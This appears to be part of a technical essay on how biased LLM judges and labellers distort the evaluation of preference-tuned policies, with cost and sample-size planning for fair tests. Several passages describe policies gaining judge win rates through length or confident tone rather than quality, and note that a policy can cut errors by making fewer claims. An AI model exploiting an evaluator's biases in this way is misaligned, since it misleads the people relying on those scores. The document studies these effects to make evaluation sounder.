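All the numbers in this example are invented. Labeller A agrees with people on 75% of test pairs and labeller B on 70%. B and the evaluating judge both overrate long answers. Each labeller's verdicts train a copy of the same policy. Policy A's answers become 0.6 points better than the starting model's and stay the same length. Policy B's become 0.4 points better and 100 words longer. People respond only to quality, while the evaluating judge adds 0.5 points for every 100 extra words. The formula that turns reward-model scores into probabilities then gives these win rates against the starting model:

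| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's agreement with people | 75% | 70% |
| Win rate, people | 65% | 60% |
| Win rate, evaluating judge | 65% | 71% |

A team that saw only the last row would choose labeller B, even though it agrees less with people and trained the worse policy. This reversal happens only when the labeller and the evaluating judge share a bias. If the evaluating judge overrated headings instead, and neither policy had learned to write more of them, it would rank the two policies correctly.

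### Judges that score their own students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

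The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its win rate when the other student's teacher is the judge. The last column of the table converts the score to a difference in percentage points, assuming that the two students are equally good and the two judges equally biased. All the rows use Mistral 7B with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers.

| Link between the judge and the training data | Leakage score | Win rate from related and other judge |
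|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% | 62% and 38% |
| The judge is from the same series as the writer | 8.9% | 54% and 46% |
| The judge is from the same family but another series | 2.8% | 51% and 49% |
| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% | 53% and 47% |
| The student saw a few of the judge's answers as examples, without training on them | −2.7% | 49% and 51% |

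The DPO row comes closest to using judges as labellers. It suggests that a judge's labels pass on its preferences much less than its written answers do. A five-point gap between judges would still be enough to reverse the order of two similar policies. But the estimate comes from one pair of judges, and the −2.7% in the last row suggests that a few points could be chance. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the pair, leakage was close to zero even when the judges had written the training answers.

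The score also isn't compared with human judgments, so it shows that each judge rates its own student higher than the other judge does, but not which judge agrees more with people.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82% of the time. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

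### Judges and their own model families

A developer might use another model from the same company as the evaluator instead of the labeller itself. Whether that is enough depends on how strongly judges favour answers from their own model family. This bias is hard to measure because the family's answers may actually be better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments of the same answers.

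In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four. They tested whether a family's answers got more support from the related judge than from the other three. Because the answers stay the same, their quality can't explain the difference. In every family, the related judge gave its answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support. The effect was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. A simpler comparison, of how one judge treats its own family and the others, had made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen's answers were better. Adding human verdicts to the analysis didn't reduce the effect.

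Other studies disagree about the size of the bias, and some find none:

- Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings of 5,364 answers to control for quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated both their own answers and their family's, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models of their families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, and a Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8.
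- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human scores for answers from three models and found no family preference.
- *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that judges favoured related models more than people and unrelated judges did, in most of the pairs it tested.
- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked each other's medical answers, and each placed its own answer 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did.

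Family names don't capture all of the similarity between models either. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured similarity by how often two models make the same mistakes, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A Qwen 72B judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The two formats aren't identical, but the judge seems to have ranked the weaker model higher.

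Much of this bias should cancel out when two policies are trained from the same starting model, because a judge from that model's family will probably favour both. The style that each policy picked up from its labeller can still distort the comparison, so the evaluator's relation to the labeller matters more here than its relation to the policy.

### The correction for length

Length is the shared bias that researchers have done most to correct. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts with

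$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

where θ is the model's advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and the last term allows for how hard the instruction is. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts only slightly more than a large one. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the corrected win rate.

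Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the ranking of 38 models and human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models that had gone through preference tuning lost the most places, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias. The win rate of one Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while that of a version of GPT-4 whose answers were less than half as long rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

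In the invented example, a perfect correction would lower policy B's win rate from 71% to 60% and restore the right order, but it wouldn't remove a shared bias towards a confident tone. The correction can also take away credit a policy deserves if some of the extra words are useful. Without it, the policy that Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels would probably have scored higher for its longer answers.

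Researchers still rely on the 2024 result. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), for example, reports the corrected win rate because it correlates with Chatbot Arena. But according to *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025), AlpacaEval now tracks Chatbot Arena less closely than it did at release. The original correlation of 0.98 was also calculated across 38 very different models. By the formula used earlier for reward models of similar quality, it would fall to about 0.44 in a group with a tenth of the spread, and two policies that differ only in their labels may be even closer together than that.

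### People and judges scoring the same policies

A few recent papers had both people and LLM judges evaluate preference-tuned models. *MaPPO* (2025) compared ordinary DPO with a modified version. People preferred the modified policy on 59.4% of prompts, and GPT-4.1 preferred it on 52.9%. The human figure counts prompts where at least three of five raters preferred the modified policy, and taking a majority moves results away from 50%. If each rater independently preferred it 55% of the time, the majority would prefer it 59% of the time. So individual raters and the judge may have preferred it at nearly the same rate.

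*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) used GPT-5-nano to judge fine-tuned models' answers to engineering and cooking questions. GPT-5-nano agreed with individual people 62% to 80% of the time, and people agreed with each other on 69% of the engineering comparisons and 77% of the cooking ones.

Such agreement suggests that the judge is generally reliable, but it doesn't show whether the judge's errors favour one policy. Suppose people prefer policy P to policy Q in 55 of 100 comparisons. A judge that disagrees with them on 30 comparisons, 15 in each direction, still gives P 55 wins, while one that disagrees on only 20, always in Q's favour, gives P 35. A developer who collects some human verdicts should therefore count the disagreements in each direction.

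A judge's agreement with people can also differ between the models it scores. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), the rank correlation between the judge's preferences and people's was 0.57 for the model before preference tuning, 0.61 after DPO and 0.68 after the paper's own method. The judge sometimes rewarded fluent but weakly supported claims that people marked down.

### What other measures can show

| Measure | Can show | Can't show |
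|---|---|---|
| Program checks, such as IFEval or unit tests | Whether an answer obeys a stated rule or code works | Whether an essay or explanation is useful |
| Exams with known answers, such as GSM8K | Knowledge and reasoning | Tone, clarity and most of what matters in open-ended writing |
| Human votes | Which answer people prefer | Errors that the voters don't check |
| A panel of unrelated judges | Whether a result depends on one judge | Biases that all the judges share |

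Program checks and exams avoid the circularity, because no judge's preferences affect the score. Human votes avoid most of it, and Frick and colleagues' blind votes are the best example among the training experiments. But people also respond to style, and they aren't always consistent. Feng and colleagues found that people's verdicts conflicted on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

A panel is the cheapest replacement for a single judge, but it adds less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another. He estimated how many independent judges would carry the same information with

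$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where k is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. On pairs of answers from RewardBench it was 2.0. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset, although a developer needs reference labels to know which judge that is.

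A panel can still reduce the bias from a related judge. If one of nine judges favours a policy by 9 points and the panel averages its members' win rates, the policy gains only 1 point. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all nine share equally, such as a preference for longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer 57% to 74% of the time, though some of those answers will have been better.

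### Why a chat score can miss a factual gain

A policy trained on factual labels from Findeis and colleagues' tool-using judge might make fewer errors while its chat win rate barely changes. This could happen because few chat prompts depend on a difficult fact, and the evaluating judge may not detect an error when there is one.

Suppose that better labels remove a factual error from 15% of a policy's answers to factual questions, and that 20% of chat prompts are factual questions. A factuality test would show a gain of 15 points, but only 3% of chat answers would improve. A judge that always preferred the corrected answer would raise the win rate against the old policy from 50% to 51.5%. A judge that preferred it 63% of the time, which is GPT-4o's accuracy with a simple prompt on long factual answers, would raise the win rate to 50.4%. If the new policy also admits uncertainty more often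 and the judge favours confident answers, its win rate could fall.

A fine-tuned model can win a judge's comparisons without doing better on exams. The small policy in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* easily beat its starting model in the judge's comparisons, but its score on the knowledge exam MMLU went from 49.8% to 49.0%, a change within the noise. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports a 62% win rate and a slight loss of exam accuracy for a 1-billion-parameter model.

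Developers who pay for more factual labels should therefore test the trained policy's factual accuracy, and use the chat win rate to check that nothing else got worse. For long answers, the factuality test should also measure how much each answer covers, because a policy can make fewer errors just by making fewer claims.

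## What a downstream test costs and how to design one

To find out whether better labels make a policy more factual, researchers have to train policies on them and compare the results. Papers on judges often don't do this. Findeis and colleagues, for example, describe the goal of labelling as agreeing with the reference labels as much as possible.

Scale is probably one reason. Their tests on long factual answers, competition code and maths used about 1,000 pairs in total, whereas the preference data for Tulu 3 8B has about 270,000. The tool steps already took most of the computing in their experiments, so they ran those steps five times and reused the results with every ordinary judge. Labelling a full training set with the same system would take far more computing, even before training began.

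### What each part costs

Calculations without a named source in this section are illustrations.

| Cost | Best-of-n | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing candidates | Once, for all judges | Once for DPO on fixed pairs, continuously in PPO |
| Labelling | Once per judge | Once per judge |
| Training | None | Several runs per judge |
| Tuning | Little or none | Several settings per judge |
| Evaluation | Once, for all judges | New answers from every trained policy |

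Testing another judge with best-of-n takes little work because every judge can score the same stored candidates. In the best-of-16 test by Malik and colleagues, adding a 114th reward model would only require scoring the candidates with that model, because the experimenters already know how good each candidate is.

The test can still require many verdicts. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and 10 candidates per prompt make 45 pairs. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 verdicts per prompt, or 72,450 in total. Scoring each candidate on its own takes 8,050.

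A judge with tools may also run searches or code for each verdict. The fact-checking tool that Findeis and colleagues built makes up to three web searches per fact by default, or up to 60 for an answer with 20 facts. At that rate, checking both answers again for each of the 72,450 verdicts could take 8.7 million searches. But the tool checks each answer separately, so a developer can store the result and reuse it in every comparison. Checking each of the 8,050 candidates once could still take up to 483,000 searches for one judge.

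Malik and colleagues published their computing costs, mostly for Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Task | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Testing an 8B reward model on RewardBench 2 | 0.13 (8 minutes) |
| Training an 8B reward model, per pass through the data | 64 |
| Training a 70B reward model | 1,280 |
| One PPO run (16 GPUs for two days) | 768 |
| The whole project | 55,000 |

RewardBench 2 has roughly 7,500 answers to score. At the same speed, an 8B reward model could score 16 stored candidates for each of 805 prompts in about 14 minutes. One PPO run takes about as much compute as 3,000 such tests. DPO takes much less compute than PPO, but each judge still requires its own runs.

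Labelling can cost more than training if there are only a few runs. The Tulu 3 preference data cost about $10,000. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, a PPO run costs about $1,500, so the labels cost as much as six or seven runs. With 16 runs per judge, training would cost more than twice as much as the labels.

### Better labels or more labels

A developer can spend a labelling budget on a more careful judge or on more pairs. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing several improvements to a small judge, Qwen 3 4B, required. They tested it on RewardBench, showing it every pair in both orders. The accuracy and computing figures below are averages over the benchmark's four categories.

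The last column gives the number of pairs the unimproved judge would have to label to provide the same training signal as one pair labeled by the improved judge. I calculated it with the DPO arithmetic from earlier.

| Change to the judge | Accuracy | Computing per verdict | Pairs from the unimproved judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Combining several verdicts | 80.0% | 3.0 | 1.1 |
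| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| A grading rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| A reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Reasoning, rubrics and reference answers take about as much compute as labelling the equivalent number of extra pairs, though the figure for reference answers probably leaves out the work of writing them. Extra pairs also need new candidates and more training time, so these three improvements are likely to be the better choice. Combining verdicts and adding worked examples bring less benefit for the compute they use.

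This assumes that the judge's errors are random and that its accuracy on training pairs matches its accuracy on RewardBench. Which improvement works best also depends on the subject. On safety questions, the rubric reached 95.3% and reasoning only 87.7%.

### How many prompts and training runs

The sample sizes below give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two policies that a judge compares directly, they are:

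| True win rate | Prompts needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

AlpacaEval compares each policy with a third model, so comparing two policies involves two uncertain win rates. Telling 50% from 55% then takes about 1,600 prompts per policy, if the two policies' results on the same prompt are unrelated. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which would be just enough to detect a 55% win rate if the two policies were compared directly.

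An imperfect evaluating judge further increases the number of prompts needed. If the judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%, and detecting the advantage takes about 2,200 prompts instead of 780.

Using more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose the scores of policies trained on the same labels have a standard deviation of 1 point because of random differences such as the order of the data. Detecting a 1-point difference between two labellers then takes about 16 runs per labeller. With PPO runs like those of Malik and colleagues, that comes to about 24,600 GPU-hours, nearly half of what their whole project used. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 4 runs per labeller by the same calculation, or about 6 if the experimenters also have to estimate the standard deviation from those runs.

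The standard deviation of 1 point is an assumption, but it seems about right. Two pairs of the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment are listed with the same base model, training data and settings. The policies trained with them differ by 0.8 points in one pair and 1.3 in the other, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8, though two pairs are very little evidence. Both differences are still larger than the 0.7 points between the best and worst of Tulu 3's five judges. With a standard deviation of 1 point, confirming a 0.7-point gap would take about 32 runs per judge.

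Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, describe a way to estimate this noise with less compute, by measuring how much scores vary between the last saved versions, or checkpoints, of a single training run. However, they studied pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks on which these models' scores varied a lot also tended to vary a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order). On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, scores for the last 30 checkpoints of a small model ranged over 1.7 points.

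They define a benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last checkpoints. Both are divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether small models would rank training datasets in the same order as larger models did, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure predicted this alone.

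A team comparing labellers could use this ratio to choose its benchmarks before seeing the labellers' results. It could also average each policy's scores over the last few checkpoints, which reduced noise in the pretraining experiments and requires no extra training. In preference tuning, the team should first check that scores have levelled off, because a policy may still be improving or getting worse near the end of a run.

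### Correlations across a few reward models

Some studies train policies with many different reward models and report how well the reward models' benchmark accuracy predicts the policies' results. The number of reward models limits how precisely such a study can estimate that relationship, however many prompts it uses. For example, a correlation of 0.5 across 17 reward models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.79.

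Of the two main correlations from Malik and colleagues, the one for best-of-16 is more precise. It is 0.87 across 113 reward models, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.91. The correlation for PPO is 0.72 across 17 reward models, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.89. Both intervals are calculated as if the reward models were independent, although many share a base model or data. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 reward models, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85.

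*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used only six. Its benchmark tests whether a reward model can identify which answer suits a particular user. Each question comes from a real user and has a list of points that user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers those points and one that deliberately avoids them. In the main test, the reward models get the question but not the user's history.

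To check whether accuracy on these pairs predicts downstream results, the researchers used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and PPO training. The answers came from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored them against each user's list of points. Without selection or PPO training, the small model averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
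|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |

Ma and colleagues tested six reward models, which is too few to support their conclusion that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. They report rank correlations between accuracy and results of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. If accuracy had no connection with the results, correlations at least this high would occur by chance 33% of the time for best-of-16 and 25% for PPO. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach 0.89 to pass the usual 5% test.

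A single reward model can also change the result greatly. InternLM2 1.8B has the lowest accuracy but the second-best results in both tests. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.70 and 0.90. There is no good reason to leave it out, but an estimate that depends so heavily on one model is unreliable.

The paper also claims that its benchmark predicts results much better than two earlier ones, whose correlations for best-of-16 are both 0.09. With only six models, swapping a few places in the ranking is enough to raise the correlation from 0.09 to 0.26. On another measure, NDCG, the new benchmark scores 0.92 for best-of-16, but about two thirds of the maximum score comes from putting the best reward model first, which a random order does one time in six.

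Ma and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy from 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject, which makes the individual accuracies fairly precise, to within about 3 points. They argue that the small number of models therefore isn't a problem, but having this many pairs doesn't make the correlation between accuracy and results any more precise.

Another PPO run might well have put the reward models in a different order. The researchers reported only one result per reward model, and they set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing kept the policies close to the starting model. The score of the policy trained with InternLM2 20B rose from 0.148 to 0.214 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.123 to 0.007 on arts questions.

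The judge that scored the answers agreed with people on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But each of those pairs contains one answer that covers the user's points and one that avoids them. Telling apart 16 answers from the same small model is probably much harder.

### Differences other than the labels

A comparison of labellers is informative only if the groups of training runs, or arms, differ in nothing but their labels, and it is easy to change something else by accident.

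The answers used for training may also differ between judges. If the experimenters discard every pair on which a judge's two verdicts conflict, the policy trained on that judge's labels learns from fewer and probably easier pairs than a policy trained on another judge's labels. They can avoid this by keeping every pair and giving those with conflicting verdicts a 50% label. If discarding pairs is part of the method they want to test, they can add a separate arm for it.

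A more accurate judge may also add less when each training pair has answers from two different sources, because much of what the policy learns may be the difference between those sources. Such pairs are still useful for training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) paired an answer from a stronger model with one from the policy because this gave better policies than pairing two of the policy's own answers.

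Developers at the time often trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it with preference labels from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues tested a missing baseline, which was to skip the labels and train the model to imitate GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts. Their main result was that this worked as well or better for every starting model. The labels had raised the win rate by more than 10 points with most starting models, but much of that apparent benefit came from replacing a weak teacher with a strong one. Writing an answer may even cost less than judging a pair, since a judge has to read two answers.

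The comparison may have been too favourable to imitation. GPT-4 both wrote the answers and scored the results, and Li and colleagues later found that judges favour models trained on their written answers more than models trained on their labels. The models are also old. In Geng and colleagues' more recent experiments, preference tuning added about 6 points to a model that had already been trained on example answers. Still, a team that claims its labels are worth paying for should include a comparison model trained to imitate answers from the model behind the judge.

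Tuning can also favour one arm, because settings that suit the old judge's labels may not suit the new judge's. Training settings moved Tulu 3's scores far more than the choice of judge did, so both arms need the same number of tuning attempts.

Reporting only the best of several runs can bias a comparison, even if the settings tried make no difference. When scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of four runs is about 1 point above average by luck alone. A team that tries four settings with its new judge and one with the old judge would therefore, on average, see the new judge lead by about 1 point even if the two sets of labels were equally good. Picking the best checkpoint by its test score has a similar effect, which makes small differences in the PPO results of Malik and colleagues hard to interpret. Choosing settings and checkpoints on a separate set of prompts, and using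 the test prompts only once, avoids this bias.

PPO is more complicated when the reward model splits text into word-pieces differently from the policy, which can narrow the choice of reward models. Malik and colleagues therefore used only reward models that split text the same way as their policy. This excluded the best small reward model they had trained, which was based on Qwen and scored 73.3 on RewardBench 2. DPO avoids this limit because it needs only the verdicts. Reward models from a different line than the policy's may also work badly in PPO for other reasons.

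Finally, the task may be one where a better judge can't improve the results, for example because nearly all the candidates are correct. If policies trained on two labellers' labels then perform equally well, the experimenters can't tell whether the labels were equally good or the test was too easy.

### Arms with random and perfect labels

Two extra arms can show whether a test has room to detect a difference. Both use the same pairs as the judges' arms. In one, a coin toss decides which answer is the winner. In the other, every label is correct, which requires answers that a program or an answer key can check. A team can then place each judge between the two:

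$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{judge's policy} - \text{random-label policy}}{\text{perfect-label policy} - \text{random-label policy}}$$

This is the recovery formula applied to trained policies. The starting model is not a good substitute for the random-label arm, because training changes a model even when the labels carry no information. In experiments by Gao, Alon and Metzler, random labels made the policy slightly worse.

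Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on reversed labels, and these served as a control. The worst one produced a policy that scored far below the starting model. This shows that the experiment could detect a terrible reward model, but it is little evidence that the experiment could detect a small difference in reward model quality. The other two policies scored no lower than the starting model, so reversed labels don't provide a predictable lower limit on policy scores.

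The difference between the random and perfect arms helps a team predict how many runs it will need. Suppose that two judges have accuracies of 70% and 80%, which means 40% and 60% of the full starting signal in DPO. If gains are proportional to this signal, their policies should differ by a fifth of the gap between the two control arms. With a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the requirements are:

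| Gap between perfect and random labels | Expected difference between the judges | Runs per judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.6 points | 44 |
| 5 points | 1 point | 16 |
| 10 points | 2 points | 4 to 6 |

Testing judges on a task where labels matter a lot is therefore much more efficient than adding runs on a task where they don't. Even with a 10-point gap, a judge that is right 80% of the time would beat one that is right 78% of the time by only 0.4 points, and confirming that would take about 100 runs per judge. Tools' gain over ArenaHard on long factual answers was this small, so a training experiment on it would hardly be worth running.

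A fine-tuned model's gains may not be proportional to the accuracy of the judge's labels. With many pairs and long training, random labeling errors matter less, so models trained with different judges end up closer in quality. A test with fewer pairs should detect a difference between judges more easily, though its result may not hold for a larger training set.

### A test in three stages

A team can save money by starting with the cheap tests and continuing only if they show a difference.

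The test that takes the least work is an accuracy test on pairs of answers written by the policy the team intends to improve. The two judges label the same pairs, and the team collects reference labels only where the judges disagree, since the other pairs can't affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of pairs and the new judge is right on 60% of those, its overall accuracy is 2 points higher. Detecting this difference takes about 190 reference labels on disagreements, compared with about 1,900 on randomly chosen pairs. Findeis and colleagues compared accuracies of 80% and 78% on only 100 pairs. If the judges almost never disagree, their labels will train almost the same policy, and the team can stop testing.

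The next test is best-of-n on stored candidates. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the team scores their quality once. The team can then draw groups of 2, 4 or 8 from the 16 to see how the results change, which gives an early warning of errors that grow as the judge selects from more candidates. Comparing each judge's choices with a random pick, the greedy answer and, for maths, a majority vote shows whether either judge is worth using. If the two judges choose different candidates on 40% of prompts and the new judge's choice is better on 55% of those, detecting the difference takes about 2,000 prompts.

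A judge that fails this test could still provide better training labels, because training combines verdicts on many pairs, while best-of-n relies on a few verdicts at a time. But the team would need a specific reason to expect that before paying for dozens of runs.

For the training test, the team can draw a fixed set of answer pairs at random from the policy's answers to prompts that are not in the test set. Every arm gets the same pairs, starting model, number of training steps and tuning budget, and only the labels differ. It makes sense to run the random-label and perfect-label arms first, with three or four runs each. If their average scores are nearly the same, no judge can show a benefit on this task, and the team can skip training on the judges' labels. Otherwise, the team can use the gap between the two arms and the variation within them to estimate how many runs each judge needs.

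The team should then measure whatever the labels were meant to improve, such as the number of factual errors, with an evaluator unrelated to either labeller. Using the same random seeds in every arm takes no extra compute and may cancel some of the variation, though small changes in the labels can still make two runs diverge.

If the new judge costs more per label, the team can add an arm in which the old judge labels more pairs for the same total cost. Suppose the old judge is right 70% of the time and the new one is right 80% of the time at twice the price. The old judge can then label twice as many pairs, but it needs 2.25 times as many to match the new one, so it should do slightly worse. The new judge's lead should be larger if the old judge's errors are systematic.
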